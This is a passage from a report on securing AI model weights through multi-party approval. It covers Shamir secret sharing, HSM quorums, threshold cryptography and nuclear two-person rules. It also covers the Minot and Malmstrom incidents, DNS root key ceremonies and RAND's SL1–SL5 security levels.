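Few companies can arrange all of this for every request. A developer could still require that at least one approval for exporting weights come from outside the requester's team and through a separate login system. It could also check old permissions, since a forgotten one can link two parties that look separate, as in the Ronin case.

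### Dividing a key

The quorums described so far are enforced by a computer, which could be programmed to act without the required approvals. Cryptography can enforce a quorum without relying on a program to follow the rules. The developer encrypts the weights, making the files unreadable without the key, and then divides the key among several people.

The obvious ways to divide a key among approvers work poorly. If a key is cut into five pieces, losing one makes the other four useless, and each piece leaves its holder with less of the key to guess. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

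Shamir's solution, now known as secret sharing, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To divide a secret so that any two people can recover it, the owner draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each person a different point on the line.

Suppose the secret is 7. The owner picks a random slope, say 5, which makes the line y = 7 + 5x. The owner does all the arithmetic modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. At x = 1 the line gives 12, which becomes 1. At x = 2 it gives 17, which becomes 6, and at x = 3 it gives 22, which becomes 0. The three shares are (1, 1), (2, 6) and (3, 0).

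Any two of the three holders can recover the secret, which is the value of y at x = 0. The holders of (1, 1) and (2, 6) see y rise by 5 when x rises by 1, so the slope is 5. Stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The holders of (2, 6) and (3, 0) see y change by −6, which is also 5 modulo 11, and stepping back two places from x = 2 gives 6 − 10 = −4, or 7 again. The holders of (1, 1) and (3, 0) see y change by −1, which is 10 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is 5 and they also get 7.

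One share reveals nothing about the secret. Someone who holds only (2, 6) can't tell whether the secret is 0 or 1, because a line through that point could start at 0 with slope 3 or at 1 with slope 8, since 1 + 16 = 17, which becomes 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, and the owner chose the slope at random from all eleven, so the share doesn't make any secret more likely than another. Faster computers don't help, because the share doesn't contain the information.

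The remainders are essential to this. In ordinary arithmetic with a positive whole-number slope, someone holding the point (1, 12) would know that the secret was below 12.

For larger quorums, the owner replaces the line with a curve that takes more points to determine. Three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, meaning its highest power of x is k − 1. The prime that replaces 11 must be larger than both the secret and n. Real keys are often 256 bits long, which requires a prime of at least 77 digits.

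Each share is about as long as the secret. Dividing a two-terabyte model among five people would create five two-terabyte shares, so developers would divide the short key instead.

Shamir recommended splitting a key into n = 2k − 1 shares, any k of which can recover it, as in 3-of-5. The owner can then lose two shares and still recover the key, while a thief with two shares learns nothing about it. Blocking an action takes three refusals under 3-of-5 but only one under 5-of-5.

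A developer can also renew the shares without changing the secret by drawing a new curve that meets the axis at the same point. Old shares do not combine with new ones, so a thief who steals one share before the renewal and another after it cannot use them together. A developer should renew the shares when a shareholder leaves and have the remaining holders destroy their old ones. If somebody has already recovered the key itself, renewal does not help, and the developer has to encrypt the files again under a new key.

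Shamir suggested giving more shares to more important people. With a threshold of three, for example, a company's president who held three shares could act alone. For model weights, this would bring back the single point of failure that the quorum was meant to remove.

### Where the quorum takes effect

The simplest way to enforce a quorum is a policy check in software. The key stays whole in a key-management service, which counts approvals before using it. Google describes a shared authorization library that lets engineers add multi-party approval to an operation by changing a configuration file. Quorum rules can be detailed. Fortanix's *Group Quorum Policy*, the manual for a commercial key manager, gives an example rule that requires approval from one of two named people, three of five others, and two of four programs.

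When software checks the approvals, the protection is only as good as the program and its settings. Fortanix requires the existing quorum to approve a change to the quorum policy, but plugins, small programs that customers add to the product, ignore the policy unless their code asks for approval. Adding users to a group does not always need a quorum either, so where a rule counts approvals from any administrators instead of named people, someone may be able to add a fake approver. Anyone who can replace the service's software or read its memory can get the key without approvals.

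A second method is to give people Shamir shares of the key and rebuild it when they need it. Someone who steals the server's disk then doesn't get the key, because it isn't stored there. In Shamir's example, executives carry magnetic cards, and a machine signs the company's cheques when any three cards are inserted. The machine makes a temporary copy of the key, uses it, and destroys it.

For that moment, one machine holds the whole key. An attacker who has tampered with the machine beforehand can keep the key, however careful the shareholders are. The person who first created and divided the key also saw all of it. This method would be a bad way to approve daily work, but it suits rare tasks, such as recovering a backup, for which the holders can meet around a computer that has never been connected to a network.

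A hardware security module (HSM) avoids exposing the key in this way because it is a tamper-resistant device that creates and uses keys without letting them out. The quorum controls what people can tell the device to do. Customers using Thales's Luna modules can divide the secret that logs in to a powerful role among physical keys held by different people. The module recombines the portions internally and, according to Thales's *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, checks that nobody has offered the same portion twice. Thales advises customers to choose a quorum that will always be available, with enough extra holders to cover holidays, illness and business travel. The ceremony that protects the internet's root key also relies on several people to activate an HSM.

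Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses signatures instead of a divided login in its CloudHSM service. AWS says at least two users must sign a token before the device runs a command that needs a quorum. Each user signs with their own key, registered in advance.

The commands AWS lists for quorum approval include administrative ones, such as creating users, changing passwords and setting the quorum itself. For individual keys, AWS lists signing, sharing, changing attributes, wrapping (encrypting one key with another) and unwrapping (reversing that), but not plain decryption.

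Developers usually encrypt large files in two layers. A file key encrypts the weights, and a master key inside the HSM encrypts the file key. If the developer wrapped the file key, AWS can require a quorum to unwrap it. If the developer instead encrypted the file key as ordinary data, recovering it is a plain decryption, and one user may be enough.

In threshold cryptography, no device holds the whole key. NIST (2025) describes a threshold scheme as one that performs an operation such as signing or decryption "in a distributed manner" while the key remains divided among several parties. Each party uses its own share to do part of the calculation, and a program combines the results.

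The shares of 7 can illustrate this. In one common kind of encryption, a locked message comes with a number, and the recipient unlocks the message by raising that number to the power of the secret key. If the number is 2 and the arithmetic is modulo 23, the whole key, 7, gives 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13.

The two shareholders can compute 13 without the key. The first, whose share is 1, computes 2¹ = 2. The second, whose share is 6, computes 2⁶ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. For these two shares, the secret equals twice the first minus the second (2 × 1 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11). Doubling an exponent squares the power, and subtracting one exponent from another divides the powers, so the combining program computes 2² ÷ 18. Modulo 23 the answer is 13, because 13 × 18 = 234, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the result from the key because powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat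 every eleven steps, and the shares are also computed modulo 11.

Nobody, including the combining program, ever calculated 7. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could work out the shares from the partial results, but ordinary computers can't feasibly do this with numbers hundreds of digits long. In some schemes the parties also create the key together, already divided, so no one starts with a whole key that could be stolen.

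An attacker must then break into k separate machines, but separating them helps only if they differ from one another, as the approvers should. Three servers that run the same software under one administrator are a single target. Each machine also needs a way to check whether it should take part in a request. If the machines answer every request automatically, the key is safe from theft but anyone who can send requests can use it.

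Ready-made standards are still some way off. ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes schemes that sign and decrypt "without ever reconstructing the keys". NIST is collecting designs for such schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) set out the final terms in January. By October NIST had listed 60 previews of submissions, including designs for signatures, public-key decryption and AES, the cipher commonly used to encrypt large files, but had not yet set deadlines for the full submissions.

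### After the key is released

All these methods protect weights in storage. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file format for distributing encrypted models, assumes that the attacker has the entire file but not the key, and leaves protecting the service that hands out keys out of scope. Encryption replaces the problem of guarding terabytes in many places with that of guarding a short key and deciding who gets it.

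However, a running model's weights have to be readable in memory. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), they stay in the AI chips' memory for as long as the service runs, which may be for millions of requests. An administrator who can read that memory doesn't need the key, and the people who hold shares of the key won't know that the weights were read.

In confidential computing, the processor runs the model in a protected area that the machine's other software, including the cloud company's, cannot read. The hardware can also sign a statement of what code is running there, known as remote attestation, so a key service can refuse any machine running unapproved code. A quorum cannot approve every restart of every server, but it can approve the exact software version that may receive the key. The key service can then release the key automatically to machines running that version.

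The weights are still readable inside the chip's memory. According to Jain and colleagues, confidential computing on current AI chips controls who can read the memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights at every step would be too slow. Someone with physical access and the right equipment might bypass this control. Jain and colleagues also report that confidential computing slows the model by about 10 to 20 per cent. Most models in service run without it.

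In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda by researchers at RAND, the security company Irregular and elsewhere, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attack by the most capable states. They propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and run the model inside it, so that users could send questions and receive answers without the weights ever leaving. It would protect a whole model as an HSM protects a key. Engineers have yet to build one for frontier models, and somebody would still have to load the weights into it, which is a copy that a quorum can approve.

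## Two-person control in nuclear forces and key ceremonies

Multi-party rules for model weights are a few years old, and outsiders can see little of how they work in practice. Nuclear forces and organizations that protect important cryptographic keys have used similar rules for decades. Many of those rules and several of their failures are public.

### Two people and a weapon

The US Air Force's rule, called the two-person concept, is meant to minimise and detect opportunities for a lone individual to do something wrong to a nuclear weapon, the system that launches it, or a critical component, according to the *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020).

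Each member of a two-person team must be certified by a programme that screens for personal reliability, have finished nuclear safety training, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to promptly detect an incorrect act. The Air Force also bars two people who have only interim certification from forming a team, and it does not let a guard who controls the entrance to an area count as the second person for somebody working inside it.

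The Air Force marks areas where the two-person rule applies as no-lone zones. It puts the signs inside the entrance because signs outside would show strangers where to look. When a storage vault for critical components is empty, each entrance has either two padlocks that one person cannot open alone or one lock that takes two separate combinations.

A violation occurs when a lone person in such a zone could have tampered with something, whether or not they did. Everyone who notices must report it. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is acceptable if the colleague could not have reached anything that matters, for example in a lavatory. The rule covers opportunities because successful tampering may leave no trace. An AI company could likewise treat every unwatched, unapproved session on a machine that holds weights as an incident, even if nothing seems to be missing.

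Staff may break the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, but they must report it afterwards. A war exercise does not count as an emergency. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) forbid anyone to fire a weapon without a valid, authenticated order, whatever the emergency. Emergency access to model weights needs the same kind of limit, so that no emergency allows staff to publish a model or delete its backups without authorization.

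### How a missile crew launches

The rule is most elaborate for the Minuteman III, the U.S. missile kept in underground silos. Two officers are on duty in each launch control centre. One may sleep, but both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act when the centre is in one of the more dangerous states that the U.S. Air Force lists. These include an open container of authenticators (the materials for checking that an order is genuine), a doubtful seal on a launch panel, an unsecured blast door, and a visitor in the room.

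Certain senior commanders may visit without waking the second officer, but only if the commander is the sole visitor, holds reliability certification, does not know the current unlock values, and has never had access to the Air Force's studies of how an unauthorized launch could happen. At AI developers, the people who test the approval system for weaknesses would be poor choices as approvers because they know how to get around it.

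Before the crew sends any launch command, both officers must authenticate the order. They then turn two keys within a short interval. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, a reference page, explains that the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. This is an engineered control in Pedersen's sense, since the distance stops even a lone officer who wants to break the rule.

A launch command from one centre counts as a single vote. If a second centre in the squadron also votes, the missiles launch. If no second vote arrives, a timer runs for at least 30 minutes before the single vote takes effect, which gives the other crews time to notice the command and cancel it. At least two centres must normally be able to monitor every silo in the squadron and inhibit a launch from it. If only one can, the crews either lock the missile in a safe position or remove the launch codes from that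 centre, so that it can stop a launch but not start one.

So if nobody objects, the launch eventually goes ahead. An earlier section advised against this rule for weights, because an attacker can file a request while the approvers sleep. The Air Force accepts it because the missiles have to work after an enemy has destroyed the other centres. No AI developer needs to export a model after losing most of its approvers, so an unanswered request for weights should expire. The ability to cancel is still worth copying. A developer could delay each approved export by several hours and let any one of a group of people in different offices stop it during that time.

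### Giving an order and carrying it out

All these controls apply to people who carry out a launch order. The president alone can give one, and no law requires the consent of the defence secretary, Congress or any general. The president proves who they are to a military command centre with codes from a card. Officers lower in the chain of command then check that the order came from the president through the proper channel, but not whether it is wise.

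In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how a crew could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Officers may refuse an illegal order. In 2017 senators asked Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the US nuclear forces, what would happen next if a commander refused one, and he said he did not know exactly.

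The main argument for leaving the launch decision to one person is that there may be no time to consult anyone else. A missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, and a president who had to find a second official might lose the chance to respond, which could tempt an enemy to strike first. The argument is much weaker when the United States would be striking first, because there may be days to consult. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that a first strike should also require the defence secretary to certify that the order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. The United States has not adopted this.

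An approval system for weights can have the same gap. It can confirm that two engineers agreed to publish a model on the chief executive's instruction, even if nobody else had to approve that instruction. The section on release discusses who holds that authority at an AI company.

### Minot, 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody on board knew about. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. The bomber carried twelve of these missiles on two racks called pylons, one under each wing.

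The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel that advises the US defence secretary, traced the error to a change of plan. Staff at Minot had swapped one of the two scheduled pylons for another whose missiles had parts nearer their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' daily work documents, which still listed the original pylons. As a result, nobody removed the warheads from the replacement pylon before it was flown.

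Four checks should each have caught the mistake. The breakout crew, which opened the storage building, had to verify every weapon inside before any other work began there. The convoy crew had to verify the missiles before towing them, the crew chief before accepting them at the aircraft, and the aircrew before taking off. None of them did so properly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, an officer in the aircrew inspected only the pylon with the harmless missiles. At Barksdale, the bomber's load sat on the ramp for nine hours before a convoy crew followed the procedure and found the warheads.

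All four groups believed that these missiles carried no warheads, so their errors were not independent. If they had been, and each group had missed the warheads one time in ten, all four would have missed them once in ten thousand flights. Approvals for weights also stop being independent when an approver sees a colleague's consent already on the request and takes it as evidence that someone has looked.

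The checks had become less strict over the years. To save time, crews had begun connecting the trailer during the first check, which should have taken about 45 minutes. Minot had once marked harmless pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 it used a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each crew to check serial numbers and sign a form when it handed bomber weapons to the next crew, though it kept this rule for missile warheads. When the Defense Science Board asked other crews about their checklists, some did not think "verify" meant they had to go and look.

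Inspectors had detected none of this. Their readiness inspections tested only a limited part of the work, sometimes the preparation of a single aircraft. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which the defence secretary appointed in June 2008, described a serious erosion of focus, expertise and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work. Frequent inspection was not enough to fix these problems. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that a further Defense Science Board review, about three and a half years after the flight, found progress but serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units.

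For weights, the custody form is the easiest part to adopt. The receiving system can check the model's hash against the approval, and it does this the same way on the five-hundredth transfer, when a person would be tempted to sign before checking.

### Malmstrom, 2014

The two-person concept requires the second person to know enough to notice a wrong act. The Air Force tests its launch officers' knowledge every month. In January 2014 it announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers, some by text message. Investigators had found the messages while looking into illegal drugs. They first implicated 34 officers, and within weeks the number rose to 92, almost half of the launch officers at the base.

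The pass mark was 90 per cent, and most of the officers could probably have passed honestly. But commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so anything less than a perfect mark felt like a failure. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom from their posts, and it later made the monthly tests pass or fail. It maintained that the cheating had not endangered the missiles, and no evidence has emerged that it did.

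Still, officers worked hundreds of shifts on the strength of test results that showed little about what they knew. The people who were supposed to report one another's wrongdoing had also kept quiet together about something most of them probably considered minor. A company that wants approvers to understand what they approve has to test them too, and should avoid rewarding them based on a metric, especially approvals per hour.

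### Secret codes and system administrators

The spy case closest to a theft of weights is that of John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy. From the late 1960s, Walker sold the Soviet Union key lists, which gave the daily settings for the Navy's cipher machines. The job often left one person alone with the lists, so Walker could photograph them and return the originals to the safe. After retiring in 1976, Walker kept spying through others, including Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman. The ring lasted until 1985, by which time Walker's former wife had told the FBI about it. According to one defector, the Soviets decrypted more than a million messages.

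After the arrests of Walker and Whitworth, the United States required two-person integrity for top-secret keying material. While the material is out of storage, two authorized people must keep each other and the material in sight. In storage, it is kept behind two locks, and no one may know both combinations. This rule would have hampered Walker, who copied the material alone. It would have helped less if he and Whitworth had served on the same ship and shift.

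In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA), copied a large number of secret documents and gave them to journalists. The access controls were working as designed, since system administrators often need access to files they have no reason to read in order to keep computers running.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that June that the agency was introducing a two-person rule for system administrators, which would require two people to be present to enter server rooms or move data onto portable drives. In August Alexander said the agency also meant to cut its system administrators by about 90 per cent and automate their work. The cuts would make the two-person rule more practical, because a few dozen people can work in pairs much more easily than a thousand.

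Putting the two-person rule into practice took years. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2016 that the NSA still did not consistently lock its server racks and had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. The NSA had a large budget and a recent disaster to learn from, yet it struggled to enforce the rule it had announced. AI developers have less experience guarding secrets and lack the NSA's legal powers over staff.

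### A root key ceremony

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. An attacker who can forge its answers can send users to a false site, so the operators of many names sign their answers, and each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below it. Software all over the world has a copy of the public key for the top level, the root. Everyone who relies on the signatures therefore depends on the security of the matching private key, the root key-signing key.

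ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the key, and its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers operates it as part of the IANA functions. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff and outside representatives usually meet four times a year, and in a typical ceremony they use the key to sign a set of lesser keys that will last three months. Verisign, the company that maintains the root, uses those lesser keys for everyday signing.

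ICANN has two secure facilities, one in El Segundo, California, and a complete replica in Culpeper, Virginia. Each has one safe for the HSMs that contain the key and another for the credentials that activate them. The credentials, originally smart cards, are in locked boxes in the second safe. Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community who, according to the help page *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, bring the box keys and witness the ceremony. The officers cannot open the safe without the staff, who need the officers to open the boxes without force.

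A ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. A ceremony administrator leads the group through a published script, and an internal witness notes the time of each step and any departure from it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) also provides for outside witnesses.
2. Two staff members, the safe controllers, open one safe each. The crypto officers unlock their boxes, and everyone compares the serial numbers on the sealed bags with those from the last ceremony.
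3. The administrator starts a laptop that has no hard disk, so it cannot keep anything, and connects it to an HSM.
4. Three of the seven officers' credentials go into the HSM, one after another.
5. A Verisign representative reads aloud, as a list of words, the hash of the file that Verisign wants signed. The others compare it with the hash on the screen.
6. The HSM signs. The signatures leave the room, and the key stays in the device.
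7. The group shuts down the HSM, puts everything into new sealed bags, and returns them to the safes.

The three officers must stay for as long as the HSM is active. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) bars them from working for ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, and requires them to come from separate organisations. It also gives the PIN for every smart card, 11223344. A secret PIN would add little security when three independent people must produce the cards in front of witnesses, and a forgotten PIN could stop the ceremony.

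ICANN streams the ceremony for anyone to watch. *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) describes how everyone else checks each step. Auditors review the operation every year, and IANA reported a sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions for the period to 30 November 2025. Such an audit tests whether staff followed the written controls. It is better evidence than most organisations can offer, although it would not reveal a flaw inside an HSM.

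The backups have a stricter quorum. A second group of seven outsiders holds secret shares of the key that encrypts them, and five of the seven are needed to rebuild the key. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. With the invented 2 per cent risk from the previous section, an attacker would control three of seven people about once in 3,800 cases and five of seven about once in 15 million. The higher quorum causes little inconvenience, because ICANN needs the shares only if it has lost the working devices.

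Two of the rules for transporting a new root key would suit model weights. ICANN may not put the key into service until every facility has its copies, and if staff lose track of a backup on the way, even briefly, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it. A developer moving a model between clouds could keep the original until the new copy has passed a check, and discard any drive with a gap in its custody record. Discarding the drive is enough only if the files on it were encrypted and the decryption key travelled separately.

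### A jammed safe and a new key

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key signing ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance found that one of the safes would not open because part of its lock had failed to retract. IANA's public notice, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), said the contents were not at risk. Some participants had already flown in. Davies, who runs the IANA services, wrote in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that the event might move to the replica site in Virginia.

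A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020). By 15 February the safe was open and a new lock was being installed (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*), and the ceremony took place about three days late. The delay didn't disrupt the internet, because the group had come to sign keys for the quarter beginning in April and still had six weeks to spare. Anyone designing a quorum for a backup of weights should allow similar slack in the schedule, because the lock can fail as well as the people.

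The pandemic led to a larger departure from the rules at the next ceremony, in April. Four outside representatives mailed their box keys to ICANN and staff acted as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*. ICANN had the right number of credentials, but its own staff held all of them, which the system exists to prevent. The group also signed enough keys for nine months instead of three. ICANN's board approved the plan, the outside representatives could watch the stream, and it is hard to see what else ICANN could have done. But by signing early, the group was giving its consent in advance, and someone then had to guard the signatures until they were due.

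The pandemic also delayed replacing the key itself. ICANN first replaced it in 2018 and had planned to do so about every three years. According to slides from the Finnish network operators' group NOG.fi, ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the HSMs were reaching the end of their life. It generated another in April 2024 and published the public half in January 2025 so that the world's DNS software could learn to trust it. According to ICANN, more than 95 per cent of the systems that report their status trusted the new key before the change.

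The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was investigating reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain name registry, JPRS. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. IANA plans to delete it on 29 April and generate the next key the following day. ICANN will also go ahead with changing the key's algorithm, according to its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026).

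### From warheads and root keys to weights

A ceremony would suit the few things that a developer does rarely and can describe beforehand, such as creating the master key for encrypted backups or sending a newly trained model to a cloud company for the first time. People from different teams could meet, read out the model's hash, and compare it with the one on the screen. Outsiders could hold some shares of a backup key, as they do for the DNS root key. An AI company would not want to broadcast the ceremony, but it could let an auditor watch.

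Two-person control is harder to apply to the everyday use of model weights. Air Force crews seldom handle a warhead, and the root key is active for only a few hours a quarter, but a popular model's weights are always in the memory of thousands of chips, and no pair of employees can sit beside each machine. ICANN solved a smaller version of this problem by having the closely guarded key sign lesser keys, held by Verisign, that do the routine signing. The equivalent for weights is for the quorum to approve the software that loads them. But a stolen working copy of a model is the whole model and doesn't expire, whereas a stolen Verisign key would be worthless within three months.

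An inventory cannot reveal that model weights have been copied. A warhead can be in only one place, so when six were mistakenly flown from Minot to Barksdale, a careful inventory at either base would have revealed the error. John Walker sold the Soviet Union copies of the Navy's key lists for about 17 years, and no pages were missing from the safe. Weights can also be copied without removing the original, so detecting theft depends on records of what was read and how much data left the building.

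Finally, the Navy could print new key lists, and ICANN can retire a root key. ICANN took almost two and a half years to start using the current root key after generating it, and a rushed replacement after a theft would be very disruptive, but it would make the stolen key useless. A developer can change the encryption key on its own copies of a model in an afternoon, but that doesn't affect a copy someone has already decrypted. The developer can only supersede the stolen weights by training a better model.

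## What security standards ask for at each level

Some of the most detailed guidance on securing model weights is in a 2024 RAND study, which sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and lists measures for each. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, so a developer can decide which attackers it needs to stop and then look up the measures for that level.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes and estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each of 38 techniques for getting at weights. They generally placed a defence against a technique in the lowest level whose attackers had more than roughly a 20 per cent chance of making the technique work, then adjusted the lists in discussion with the experts. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

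The levels are benchmarks, and RAND neither certifies companies against them nor decides which models need which level. These are its main rules on access and approval:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Access and approval |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of staff have access, and the system logs it |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | The whole relevant development team may have access, using hardware security keys |
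| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Several people approve each full copy, at least two approve sensitive code, and fixed limits apply to how many people have access |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Changes to the code that guards the weights wait at least 24 hours, and not even two people together can enter without a further check |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the weights alone, and nobody can recover a lost key |

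### Why approval starts at SL3

At SL2, RAND wants the weights kept encrypted and only on servers, not laptops. Staff must use their security keys for every sensitive action, or at least for any taken more than about a minute after they last used the key. The system records these actions in a log that nobody can edit. Researchers may still make unlisted copies, but the developer must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them.

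These measures target outsiders. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 and warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The experts' estimates for bribery show why the next level addresses insiders. They gave the two weakest classes of attacker at most a 20 per cent chance of advancing towards the weights by bribing somebody at an average technology company with only basic defences. They put the chance at 60 to 80 per cent for the class that SL3 should stop, and above 80 per cent for the most capable states. For these two stronger classes, their estimates for extortion were the same.

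The percentages are rounded judgments, and the experts' views on attacks through people varied widely. Each percentage is for the most capable attacker in its class, so a typical criminal gang would be less likely to succeed. Still, if bribery is at all likely to work, stronger logins do not help much, because a bribed engineer logs in properly. The developer needs someone else to check what the engineer does.

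### Copies and code at SL3

At SL3, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make another copy on their own. When the developer wants a full copy, for example to set up a new data centre, several people must approve that specific operation, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a set number of copies, all of which stay inside the access control system, and the developer monitors and records the copying.

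A new data centre may need the model on hundreds of machines, and if the approvers agree only to "copies for the new site", an engineer can easily hide an extra copy among them. Approving a specific number, such as 400, closes this loophole because the system can refuse to make more.

RAND does not say how many approvers it means by "multiple people." The executive comes from outside the engineer's team and is responsible for the company's security, so is less likely to approve a request casually. But the other approvers may defer to the executive, so the developer could ask the executive last, or hide each approver's answer from the others until all have replied.

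At least two people must also approve any update to sensitive code, including the software staff use to access the weights. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, whether by using a "force submit" button in the code system, editing the files directly without the usual tools, or exploiting an existing security flaw. Security staff must review sensitive actions before they take effect, even if this causes a significant delay. Permissions must be renewed periodically so that no one has lasting access.

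RAND describes three ways of letting people work on a model without being able to copy it:

- software functions that the security team has reviewed, which might take in a question and return only the model's answer;
- a server on which researchers can run any code they like, but which can send out very little data;
- an isolated room where they can use the weights freely, with no network connection and no way to bring a storage device in or out.

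The security team's review of the functions has to consider repeated use, because an engineer could call a function that returns one weight at a time until they had the whole model. Approvers benefit because they examine each function once instead of approving every question that researchers put to the model.

Besides approval, SL3 asks the developer to check the backgrounds of all employees and to screen those with access to the weights extensively every six months. The developer also tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights, partly as a deterrent, and trains them to report suspicious behaviour, because in almost 40 per cent of the convicted employee theft cases in a US Department of Defense study, somebody had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

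RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. The approval system can count as only one of these layers. If testers get through one layer, the developer should count it as a failure of the whole system, even if the other layer would have stopped them.

### How few people should have access

At SL3, no more than 100 people may use the server with limited output, no more than 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies. Each person needs a concrete reason for their access. Ordinary use of the model through an interface that returns only answers does not count toward these limits, so it can be open to the public.

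The limits become tighter as the possible damage grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of being bribed, threatened or deceived into helping a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one person helps is then about 10 per cent a year among 20 people, 22 per cent among 50 and 39 per cent among 100. The output limit makes a group of 100 tolerable because each person can take out only a little.

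The experts disagreed sharply about these numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut drastically, for example to the low tens. Others answered that such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or not worthwhile. As a compromise, RAND proposes letting only the low tens of people copy the weights and giving more people access through restricted routes. RAND thinks this removes much of the conflict between security and productivity.

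The SL3 rules would still disrupt some work. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, breaks these rules because it gives users the full weights. Developers would have to rebuild these tools or move the work, some of which is safety research, into isolated rooms.

The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and wanted modest changes to SL3 in either direction. On the levels above that, some thought SL3 was already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture were the most controversial.

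### When the attacker is a state

SL4 is meant to defend against attackers who can corrupt more than one person. The experts estimated a 40 to 60 per cent chance that a leading state-backed group could plant its own candidate in a company, compared with at most 20 per cent for a criminal syndicate. A state-backed group might plant one employee and bribe another, and the two could then approve each other's requests.

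RAND asks for guards and electronic systems on every route to the machines that hold the weights, so that one or two people cannot get in without further approval or validation. The guards and the electronic systems check each other, so an attacker has to defeat both. Hardware must also prevent anyone from editing the logs, because two corrupt administrators could otherwise erase the record of what they did.

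At least 24 hours must pass between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights. The delay gives several people a chance to see the change and block it. Without it, an attacker who has taken over several employees' laptops could propose a change at midnight and approve it from another laptop a minute later.

RAND asks for this 24-hour delay on code changes but not on copies, although the same overnight attack would work on both. The developer should count the delay in working days for both, because a 24-hour delay that starts on Friday night ends on Saturday night, when few colleagues are looking. The delay also applies to urgent repairs to the same code, unless the developer keeps an emergency route.

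At SL4, RAND also considers the possibility that the company's own leaders are a threat. It recommends that the developer vet investors and others with influence over it, and that staff know whom to tell outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official seems to be involved in improper access. Requiring an executive to approve each copy doesn't protect the weights from that executive, so the other approvers need someone outside the company to report to.

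At SL5, nobody, regardless of rank, may interact with the system without other trusted, authorized people present. As with the Air Force's teams, this two-person integrity rule helps only if the second person understands the work well enough to notice something wrong.

The policy on keys is equally strict. If someone loses the password or security key that protects the weights, nobody can recover the data. Most companies have a help desk that can restore access, so an attacker can bypass the approvers by deceiving or bribing its staff. Having no recovery route prevents this.

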